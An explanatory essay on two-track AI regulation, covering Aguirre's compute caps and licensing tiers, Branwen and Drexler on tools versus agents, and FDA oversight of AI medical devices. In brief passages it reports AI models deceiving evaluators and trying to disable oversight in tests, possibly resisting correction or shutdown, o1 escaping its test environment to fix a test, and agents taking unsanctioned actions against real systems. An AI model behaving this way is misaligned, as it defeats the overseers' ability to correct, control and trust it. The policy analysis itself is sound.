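# Regulating narrow AI while restricting general AI

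## What the proposal says, and what narrow and general mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many things they can do. A program that reads mammograms does one job. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarise a contract, write code and answer questions about chemistry, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators think the law should treat the two kinds of system differently. Under their two-track approach, companies could keep building single-purpose systems if they met standards and followed guardrails, which are required limits on what a permitted system may do or how people may use it. Governments would restrict the development itself of general-purpose systems, by capping it, licensing it or banning the most powerful systems.

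Proposals of this kind differ in scope. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, focus on policing. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools wherever these would do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers know how to evaluate it for police work. Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, covers the whole AI industry. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to outlaw superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Supporters of a ban argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that it need not take away today's chatbots or close down the self-driving car industry.

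General models already exist, and people use them in software development, legal work and scientific research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, found that the leading models match or exceed experts on standardised tests from law exams to graduate science, and that agents built on them act with limited human oversight. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

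### How developers train each kind

The developer of a narrow system starts with a task, such as detecting cancer in mammograms. The developer collects many past scans, labels each one "cancer" or "no cancer", and trains a model on them, a method called supervised learning. The model takes in a scan and outputs a probability of cancer. A formula called the loss function measures how far that probability is from the label, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) to reduce the gap. To test the finished model, the developer runs it on labelled scans that were kept out of training and counts the mistakes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call systems of this sort "task-specific" in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. If a hospital later wants a tool that spots fractures, the developer will usually build another model from scratch.

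A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 does not start with a task of that sort. Its developers gather a huge number of examples, many from the internet, and train the model to predict missing parts, such as a hidden word or the next word in a text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label it. A model that gets good at this forms an internal representation of how words and ideas go together, which it can use for tasks it wasn't trained on. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. They also reward it for answers that people prefer or code that works. Finally, they combine the model with other software to make a system. GPT-5 is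 a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

Fine-tuning can blur the line between narrow and general AI. A company can train a general model further on radiological images, and a hospital may then have to choose between the resulting mammogram reader and a narrow one that looks the same on screen. Wang and colleagues still count the fine-tuned reader as general-purpose because it relies on the original model's broad internal representation. Relins and Birks hold that the distinction must follow "the model, not the wrapper". If a general model performs any step in a chain, even just pulling names and dates out of free text, they would treat the whole chain as general-purpose when judging its safety.

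Experts disagree on some cases. Wang and colleagues classify a model mainly by how developers trained it, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the range of tasks a model can do or be adapted to do. The report therefore classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose, but Aguirre puts AI for scientific prediction among the much narrower systems he would keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* follows the safety report's definition and excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

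Lawmakers have not agreed on a definition of general-purpose AI either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or some part of it, from laws, guidance and strategies outside the United States and China. Just over two thirds do not mention the term's defining feature, the capacity to perform a variety of tasks. Many define "generative AI" by the type of content it produces. The EU AI Act is an exception, because it requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. "Frontier" AI, another common label, means the most capable general models at a given time, so a model can be general without being near the frontier.

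### Why anyone would regulate them differently

The case for letting narrow systems go ahead is that they can be tested. For the mammogram reader, it is clear what counts as a right answer. An evaluator can run it on scans it has never processed, measure how often it misses a cancer and how often it raises a false alarm, and break those rates down by age or ethnicity. A second evaluator with the same data should get the same figures. Relins and Birks add that findings carry over from one hospital or police force to the next because the task stays the same. They also say narrow systems are slow and expensive to build, which gives regulators some chance of keeping up.

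Little of this holds when a police officer asks a general model to summarise a witness statement. There is no single correct summary, and a summary can mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true. Developers rely instead on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But Wang and colleagues note that the questions often differ greatly from what people do with the models, and that a new prompt or further fine-tuning can change the results. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 experiment on tasks that a computer could mark, such as writing code. Work that passed the automatic checks was often still unfit for use. Each new use of a general model requires only writing a prompt, so uses multiply faster than anyone can study them.

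Human review is also harder for a fluent summary than for a risk score. A radiologist can weigh a risk score against what she knows about the patient, but an officer can verify a summary only by reading the file, which is the work the force bought the software to avoid. This argument seems strongest for summaries and judgements. It is weaker for tasks where checking the result takes much less work than producing it, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

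The case for restricting general systems also rests on harms that no list of uses would catch. A model that can help a student with biology may also help someone who wants a weapon, whatever purpose its developer declares. Schwab and colleagues treat two risks as unique to advanced general-purpose AI: serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control, where people cannot reliably correct a system or shut it down. This oversimplifies the weapons risk, since some specialised biological models are dangerous too. Schwab and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, concludes that regulating by use made sense only while nearly all AI was narrow. Wang and colleagues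 would still aim most rules at uses and reserve technical limits for severe risks.

### Narrow, assistive, weak and safe

Supporters of the two-track proposal can easily confuse four properties that don't imply one another. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, "weak" describes how well it does them, and "safe" describes what happens when people use it. "Assistive" describes a system's role, which is to support a person who makes the decision. An assistive system may be narrow or general.

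- AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is narrow and far from weak. It beat the best human players.
- A small language model is weak without being narrow. It will attempt almost anything a user can put into words, and do much of it badly.
- A bot that bids in online auctions is narrow but not assistive, since it places the bids itself.
- A chatbot that drafts a report for an officer to correct and sign is assistive but not narrow.

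A regulatory track for narrow AI still needs rules, and sometimes bans, because small, specialised tools can be unsafe. American courts used one such tool, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes it as mainly a statistical regression on a handful of facts, such as age and the number of prior arrests. It was narrow and weak, and it was also assistive, because judges and probation officers kept the decision. Some of them took the score for a scientific prediction about the person in front of them. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than similar white defendants. Facial recognition is also narrow, and some American state and local governments have banned its use.

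### Where the line can go

Any two-track law needs a scope boundary, a test for which track a system falls under. Lawmakers can draw this boundary in four main places.

| Boundary | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use | What purpose the maker states | What people do with the product |
| Training compute | Whether a training run passed a set size | Whether the resulting model is dangerous |
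| Measured capability | Whether a model passes a given test | What it could do with better prompts or more training |
| Design features, such as autonomy | Whether the product, as sold, acts without a person's approval | Whether someone can add that ability later |

Declared use, or "intended use", is a test that comes from product law and suits products that have an intended use. Boine and Rolnick point out that the European Commission built its 2021 draft of the AI Act around intended purpose even though GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, had come out in June 2020. A company can also get around the test by stating a narrow purpose for a model that does much more.

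Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount above which a legal duty, cap or ban applies. Thresholds are attractive because, as Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* argues, developers know of only one way to make powerful general AI, which is computation on a massive scale. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds trigger duties but don't prohibit training larger models.

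A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take between a ninth and 1/3,600 of that in two years. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold, which then covers more harmless projects too. Thresholds also miss the compute used when someone runs a model. Developers increasingly improve results by using more of it, for instance by letting the model work through more steps before it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU, US and British threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to this kind of compute.

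A definition based on measured capability comes closest to what people fear. The Sanders and Casar bill uses one, covering AI that matches or outperforms people at a broad range of mental tasks and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But a capability test depends on evaluations that work badly for general models, and it usually produces a result only after the developer has trained the model. The bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so an inspector would have to judge versions that do not yet exist.

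Aguirre defines "Tool AI" by its design features, and he would keep AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is hard to assess from the model alone, because customers can add scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan ahead and pursue goals.

Most jurisdictions have so far chosen something looser than any of these. Of the seventeen in Schwab and colleagues' survey that define general-purpose AI, fifteen define it only by a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both, so developers there have to guess whether their model is covered. Only the EU and South Korea also set a numerical threshold and let officials designate particular models.

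### How strong a restriction is

Regulating general AI is a different thing from restricting it, and public debate tends to run them together. Measures come in four strengths:

- Duties leave a company free to build and sell a model as long as it does certain things, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are of this kind.
- Approval before release makes the company wait until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and agreed.
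- Caps allow development up to a limit, for example a maximum amount of training compute.
- Prohibition rules out development, use or both. It may be permanent, or it may last until some condition holds, in which case people usually call it a pause.

Sanders and Casar's measure combines a ban with a pause. It would permanently prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Relins and Birks recommend a much more limited pause, which would keep general-purpose AI out of police operations but let companies continue developing it.

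How officials enforce a prohibition also depends on what it targets. A ban on a capability requires tests before release, a ban on a use requires monitoring what people do, and a ban on an outcome relies on incident reports and lawsuits after the fact. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so most enforcement happens only after someone has misused a system.

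## Anthony Aguirre's plan to build tools and stop short of general AI

The most detailed version of the two-track approach comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can do essentially all human mental work at or above the level of top experts, without help or supervision. He also wants governments to stop them from building superintelligence, by which he means anything far beyond full AGI.

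Aguirre would allow some general AI. General models of roughly human ability would stay legal, and his category of Tool AI includes them as long as people have guaranteed control over them. He considers generality dangerous when combined with two other properties, so a general system can be allowed if it lacks one of those two.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre rates a system as strong or weak in each property:

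- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do this.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

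Aguirre worries about AI that combines generality, autonomy and intelligence because people would lose the control they keep when one of these is missing. A narrow system has a predictable scope. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. A passive system gives answers, and nothing happens until a person acts on them. If a system is weak, people can usually catch its mistakes.

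A system strong in all three could do a person's whole job, so employers would have a reason to replace staff outright. Aguirre expects competition to push people to hand over decisions as well. A chief executive whose rivals let AI make decisions at many times human speed has to do the same, and soon she is approving plans she has no time to understand. The system may also resist correction, since almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of a shutdown. Aguirre says developers have no method, even in theory, for making an advanced system care reliably about what people want.

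The argument from competition is the stronger of the two because it would hold even if every system were perfectly obedient. To support the argument about resistance, Aguirre cites tests in which existing models, in certain circumstances, deceived their evaluators or tried to disable oversight. These tests show that such behaviour can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

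Systems with two of the properties are more useful than systems with one, but Aguirre thinks managing them will take major effort. He doesn't claim that tools are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, and general AI to a pet tiger.

### Applying the test to four systems

AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it is narrow and its moves have no effect outside the game, so it is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre rates MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns several games without being given their rules, as strong in generality as well. This seems to be because MuZero can learn a new game, so a regulator would have to decide how many games a program must be able to learn to count as general.

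Aguirre also rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence only, but that rating depends on which definition of generality the regulator uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. Under that definition, it would be strong in both intelligence and generality and would face heavier requirements.

Aguirre gives a small language model as an example of a system that is general but neither autonomous nor capable. It might also count as weak in generality, depending on how well it learns new tasks. The classification makes little difference, because his plan has no pre-training requirements in either case.

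Aguirre's plan is hard to apply to a software agent of 2026 built on a leading general model. A user describes a fault in a program, and the agent reads the code, edits files, runs tests and keeps working for hours. Aguirre rated OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that predates his essay, as strong in intelligence. If the agent works unsupervised, it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, which puts it in the zone he considers most dangerous.

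The company could dispute this by saying that the agent is narrow because it only writes code. That defence looks weak, since Aguirre reserves "narrow" for systems that their makers specifically designed and trained for a limited scope. The company could also say that an engineer reviews the code before anyone uses it. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because Aguirre does not say how much oversight is "significant". An engineer who reads every change is plainly overseeing the agent, but one who glances at a list of passed tests may not be.

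The clause about what someone could "easily" make a system do is also hard to apply. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as not autonomous, yet he also mentions AutoGPT, a program that people used to make GPT-4 attempt multi-step tasks, though it often failed. Anyone applying the test would have to decide whether a system that acts alone but does so badly counts as autonomous, and the answer might change with the next update to the surrounding software.

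### The four measures and their numbers

Aguirre proposes four measures, which range from a duty to report up to a prohibition.

The reporting duty would cover every model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run a model at that speed, and they would take roughly four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies would start with good-faith estimates every three months and later supply figures backed by cryptography. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would write the rules for counting FLOP.

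Aguirre's rules count the computing used to prepare a model's data, pre-train it and fine-tune it, including the computing used for any earlier model it was built from. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is known as distillation, the large model's training counts too. A mammogram reader fine-tuned from a general model would therefore have that model's entire total added to its own, unlike a reader built from scratch. But the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and it omits trial models that staff chose to discard, so a company could use both exceptions to lower its total.

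The second measure caps all the computing behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate of computing used to run it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. When Aguirre wrote, no company had trained a model large enough to reach the first cap. The second cap is also far above the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second that, by his estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs to handle text at human speed. Reasoning models use far more. On his rough figures, o3 would have to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve the abstract puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI as quickly as a person, so the cap would hold such a model to about human speed on that kind of work.

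Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and expects that the caps will need to change. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to general models, after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using about 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount the plan only requires companies to report. An international agency could lower the caps to compensate, and Aguirre would have chipmakers help enforce them.

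The third measure is liability law, which Aguirre thinks legislators could pass much faster than a full set of regulations. Companies that make or host systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so any company responsible for the system could be held liable for all of the harm, and the companies would have to settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

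Under what Aguirre calls safe harbours, a company would face only ordinary, fault-based liability if it showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that the system used at most a tenth of the computing the caps allow, or that the system is guaranteed to be safe. Credible estimates would be enough for the computing exemption. The other exemptions would require a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

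Strict liability gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, but a court can award damages only after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, so he adds a fourth measure, a licensing system with five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
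| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; authorities may have to approve a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
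| 4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The plan allows a company to build AGI below the caps if it gets approval, but in practice tier 3 comes close to a ban. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it, like those aircraft engineers provide. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof about the software, but nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network. Aguirre notes that such proofs now work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

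The tiers have the same timing problem as other capability tests. A developer needs approval for a tier 3 system before training starts, but the tier depends on what the finished system can do.

### A medical tool and a general agent under the plan

Suppose a company builds a mammogram reader from scratch and it performs as well as a radiologist. It is strong in intelligence only, so it falls in tier 1. The company would need no permission to train it, and would almost certainly use far too little computing power to have to report it. The authorities might ask for a safety case before release, depending on the risk. The company would face ordinary liability.

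Under Aguirre's plan, an AI mammogram reader would face fewer requirements if it performed worse. One that missed more cancers than a radiologist does would count as weak and fall into tier 0, which has no requirements. A crude risk score like COMPAS would also fall into tier 0. Aguirre designed the tiers for large-scale, acute risks and leaves everyday harms to other regulation, so the plan would need laws on medical products and discrimination alongside it.

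Suppose another company wants to build a general agent that can run a hospital's administration unsupervised, at expert level. It would have to get a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training, and report its compute if it passed either reporting threshold. Before release, it would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in the kill switch. It and the other companies involved would share strict liability for whatever the agent did. If training would take more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the company could not train the model at all.

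A company that fine-tunes a general model to read mammograms falls between these two. The general model's compute counts toward the product's total, so the company may have to report and may lose the compute exemption. It could still argue that its product is narrow or passive. But Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification, and a general model may not.

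The tiers have an exception for narrow systems with dangerous knowledge. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were passive.

### How much tools could deliver

People would give up little by restricting AGI if they could get what they want from AI without it. Aguirre says that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues in part that people have barely begun to use existing AI. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thinks that models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth if developers kept refining them.

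Aguirre also argues that researchers need better tools more than they need replacements. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and powerful tools would let them work faster. He prefers tools to AGI for their effect on wages too, citing modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which pay rises as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapses once it takes over too much. He sees room for designs between narrow and general AI. For example, a developer could use half its compute for general pre-training and half for training on a small range of tasks, to get a specialist with some common sense.

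AlphaFold is good evidence for Aguirre's plan. It changed how biologists study proteins, and Aguirre says it used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. Based on his estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-millionth of his cap.

Specialised drug discovery has also advanced since he wrote. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published results from a Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. Phase 2a trials are an early test of whether a drug works in patients, and larger trials must confirm any benefit before regulators can approve it. The need for those trials also supports Aguirre's argument, because much of the wait after a company finds a promising molecule is for trials in patients, which a more general AI could not simply skip.

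In mathematics, however, Aguirre himself reports that o3, a general model, scored 25% on problems that the research group Epoch AI designed to challenge elite mathematicians. In 2026, general models produced new results in mathematics and cryptography.

If "everything humanity wants" includes results like these, the exceptions implied by "almost" are large. Aguirre's rules could block work of this kind when it takes many agents. Suppose a developer had 10,000 agents work together on one problem, each running at the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second that Aguirre gives for producing text at human speed. Together they would use 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the top of which is his cap. The agents would also have to pass tier 3.

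Under Aguirre's plan, mathematicians could still put questions to a strong general model that only answers them. They would mainly lose the ability to let a model work for long periods without supervision, and it is unclear how much this would slow mathematics. In cryptography, a model that can find flaws in a proposed standard before anyone deploys it could also help a criminal look for flaws in standards that banks already use.

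Aguirre argues that people can wait for any benefits that only AGI could bring. If developers later learn to build AGI safely, he says, almost everyone will still share the rewards, whereas a disaster could not be undone. He accepts that waiting would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". Most of it falls on people who die of those diseases in the meantime. Its size depends on how much sooner AGI would deliver the cures. For drugs, AGI might save less time than enthusiasts hope, because trials in patients take a long time.

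### Whether competition turns tools into agents

The plan also assumes that AI tools will not become agents. The idea of a powerful AI that only advises goes back at least to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, then known for evaluating charities, compared it to Google Maps. The software works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would also do the driving.

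Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable, partly because human involvement limits speed. If people account for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI gets faster, people account for a larger share of the time. For example, if an AI takes nine minutes over a task and a person takes one minute to check it, making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from ten minutes to 1.9, and the check now takes more than half of that. A rival who skips the check finishes in under a minute.

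People who work with AI tools may also stop contributing anything. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the players let them choose more, and from about 2007 more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The argument also holds that agents end up more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about each problem. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should be at least as good as a tool, and it will be better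 where acting helps.

The logical point concerns the best possible performance and leaves out cost and risk. Branwen acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need more computing to train. The AlphaGo example is also weaker evidence against Aguirre's plan than it looks. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and the finished program is still narrow. A developer can use trial and error in training without selling a product that acts in the world.

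The economic argument is harder to answer because it depends only on customers wanting the work done. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supporters of a ban agree that labs make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They also claim that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if no one intends it. Their example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

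### Drexler's case for bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks competition will mostly favour specialised systems over a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observes that customers pay for services such as translating a text or designing a part, and that no single service needs every ability. A large set of specialised systems, including some that build new systems, could therefore do everything people want from an AGI without anyone building a single agent with goals of its own. He calls this comprehensive AI services.

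Drexler points out that nobody does biomedical research by handing the whole job to one agent, which would raise the worry that it might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. In the search for a cure for cancer, different systems would model cells, plan experiments, analyse the results and criticise one another's proposals. People would decide what to fund and what to try on patients. The law already requires much of that oversight, so a company cannot gain an edge by leaving it out.

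Drexler agrees with Branwen about fast decisions. In missile defence and high-speed trading, he expects people to hand control to AI because those who don't will lose. He disagrees about strategy, where there is usually time to think. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person can pick one quickly if necessary. Senior people also tend to want to keep their authority. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many valuable decisions must be made fast. Those in writing software may qualify, since each small choice is easy to reverse and a person who approves them all slows the work down.

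The post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many tasks. In the post's reading of his report, developers train a new model for each job. Today a translation service and a legal research service may run on the same general model. Drexler's partial answer is that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do nothing but translate. This limits what the service does, but the model underneath is no longer narrow.

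Drexler raises the other difficulty himself. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and anyone with good enough services could use them to build an agent, such as one that tries to make as much money as possible. He expects AGI to arrive unless someone actively prevents it. His argument supports the claim that society could do without general agents but leaves open whether it would choose to, which gives legislators a reason to consider rules like Aguirre's.

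### Aguirre's reply and the agents of 2026

Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. Branwen would presumably answer that customers will prefer a rival without these handicaps.

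Branwen accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them will persist. Strict liability would make agents more expensive to sell, and the caps would discourage putting everything into one huge model. Aguirre cites Drexler's services as the kind of modular design that would then become the practical choice.

Drexler foresaw that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services, as the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) recalls. Aguirre worries about the race to go beyond those services. He argued in the 2025 essay that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, which an earlier issue of Import AI covers, he adds that the more autonomous AI becomes, the less power it gives its owners and the more it absorbs. A company or country that won the race would then gain nothing from it. This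 argument might persuade a government, but it is less likely to persuade a single firm, which can profit from this year's agent even if everyone is worse off in the end. That is a reason to make the rules compulsory. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argues for purpose-built tools, with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

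Meanwhile, customers have adopted agents. In March 2025 Aguirre could still describe general AI as mostly a fairly loyal assistant that did not act on its own. That July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for paying subscribers. In March 2026 *Superintelligence and Law* described agents that write software, conduct market research, create product prototypes and make household purchases, and noted that programmers were "beginning to cede authority" to them.

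Branwen was right about what people choose when they face few obstacles. This does not settle whether Aguirre's rules would work, because the companies selling these agents did not face the strict liability he proposes. It is also consistent with Drexler's view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on his site AI Prospects, where he observes that "agentic" products mostly organise work on set tasks and don't pursue their own goals. An agent that books a holiday fits that description, but it may also run on a general model, hold the user's payment details and take dozens of steps that nobody checks. A regulator using the three-property test could therefore reasonably put it in tier 3.

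Aguirre warned in 2025 that a capability is extremely hard to roll back once it has spread. A government that adopted his tiers now would have to demand safety guarantees for products already in use and withdraw any whose makers could not provide them.

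## Medical devices: rules tied to a stated use

Aguirre's plan leaves the everyday risks of a mammogram reader to the law on medical products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied that law to AI since 1995, when it authorised the first device on its list of AI-enabled products. Companies need its permission to sell most medical AI, so this is a mature example of the guardrail track. However, the FDA looks at what the maker intends people to use a product for, not at whether the product is narrow or general.

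### From intended use to authorisation

In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a camera the size of a large pill, which takes thousands of pictures on its way through the gut. Software can pick out the pictures that may show a problem, so a doctor has fewer to review.

The maker of such software starts by stating its intended use, which determines whether the FDA has any authority over it. Federal law defines a medical device by whether its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Congress narrowed this definition for software in 2016, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The definition now excludes software intended for hospital administration, patient records, healthy living unrelated to disease, or storing and displaying certain data, as well as some software that advises health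 professionals.

If the product is a device, the FDA assigns it to class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk). The agency put capsule software in class II in December 2023 and added that decision to federal regulations on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Makers of this software must also meet requirements specific to it, called special controls, that address risks such as false positives and algorithm failures.

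The evidence a company needs depends on the class and on whether similar products are already on sale:

- A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the company must submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.
- A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can take the "de novo" route. If the FDA agrees, it creates a classification that later products can use.
- A product that resembles one already on the market can go through a 510(k) notification. The company has to show that the two are "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance, which usually takes no new clinical trial.

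A second maker of capsule software could therefore use the 510(k) route by comparing its product with the first.

An authorisation covers only the stated use, which the maker also has to put on the label. If the maker later wants to sell the software for another disease, it generally has to go back to the FDA. A doctor may still use the software for something else, since the FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise. Once the product is on sale, the maker must follow quality rules and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

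The system therefore combines approval before release with duties afterwards. It doesn't limit what kind of model a company may train or how much computing power it may use.

### Approving updates in advance

These rules assume that a device stays much the same after FDA review. A hip implant does, but a developer can keep improving software by training it on more data, and a significant change normally needs a new submission.

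In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission. The FDA accepted plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the option into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

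The maker of capsule software might plan to retrain its model each time a new camera comes out. The plan could specify the test pictures and the minimum detection rate for each new version. It would not cover an update to detect a different disease, because that would be a new intended use.

Change control plans suit narrow systems because the maker controls the model and knows which task to test. They are harder to write for a product built on another company's general model. If that company updates its model, the medical product may behave differently even though the product's maker has changed nothing. The FDA is now asking how makers could detect such changes.

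### How well companies have tested their devices

Requiring approval before release hasn't stopped companies from building narrow medical AI. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,230 are for radiology. Companies brought 1,553 of the 1,614 (96%) to market through the 510(k) route and only 21 through premarket approval. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, up from 65 in 2018.

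There is little trial evidence for most of these devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

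The other 1,354 may still have been tested. A company can measure accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial, and this kind of search would miss unpublished tests that only the FDA received. But an accurate tool may not help patients, for example if doctors ignore its warnings or would have found the same problems without it.

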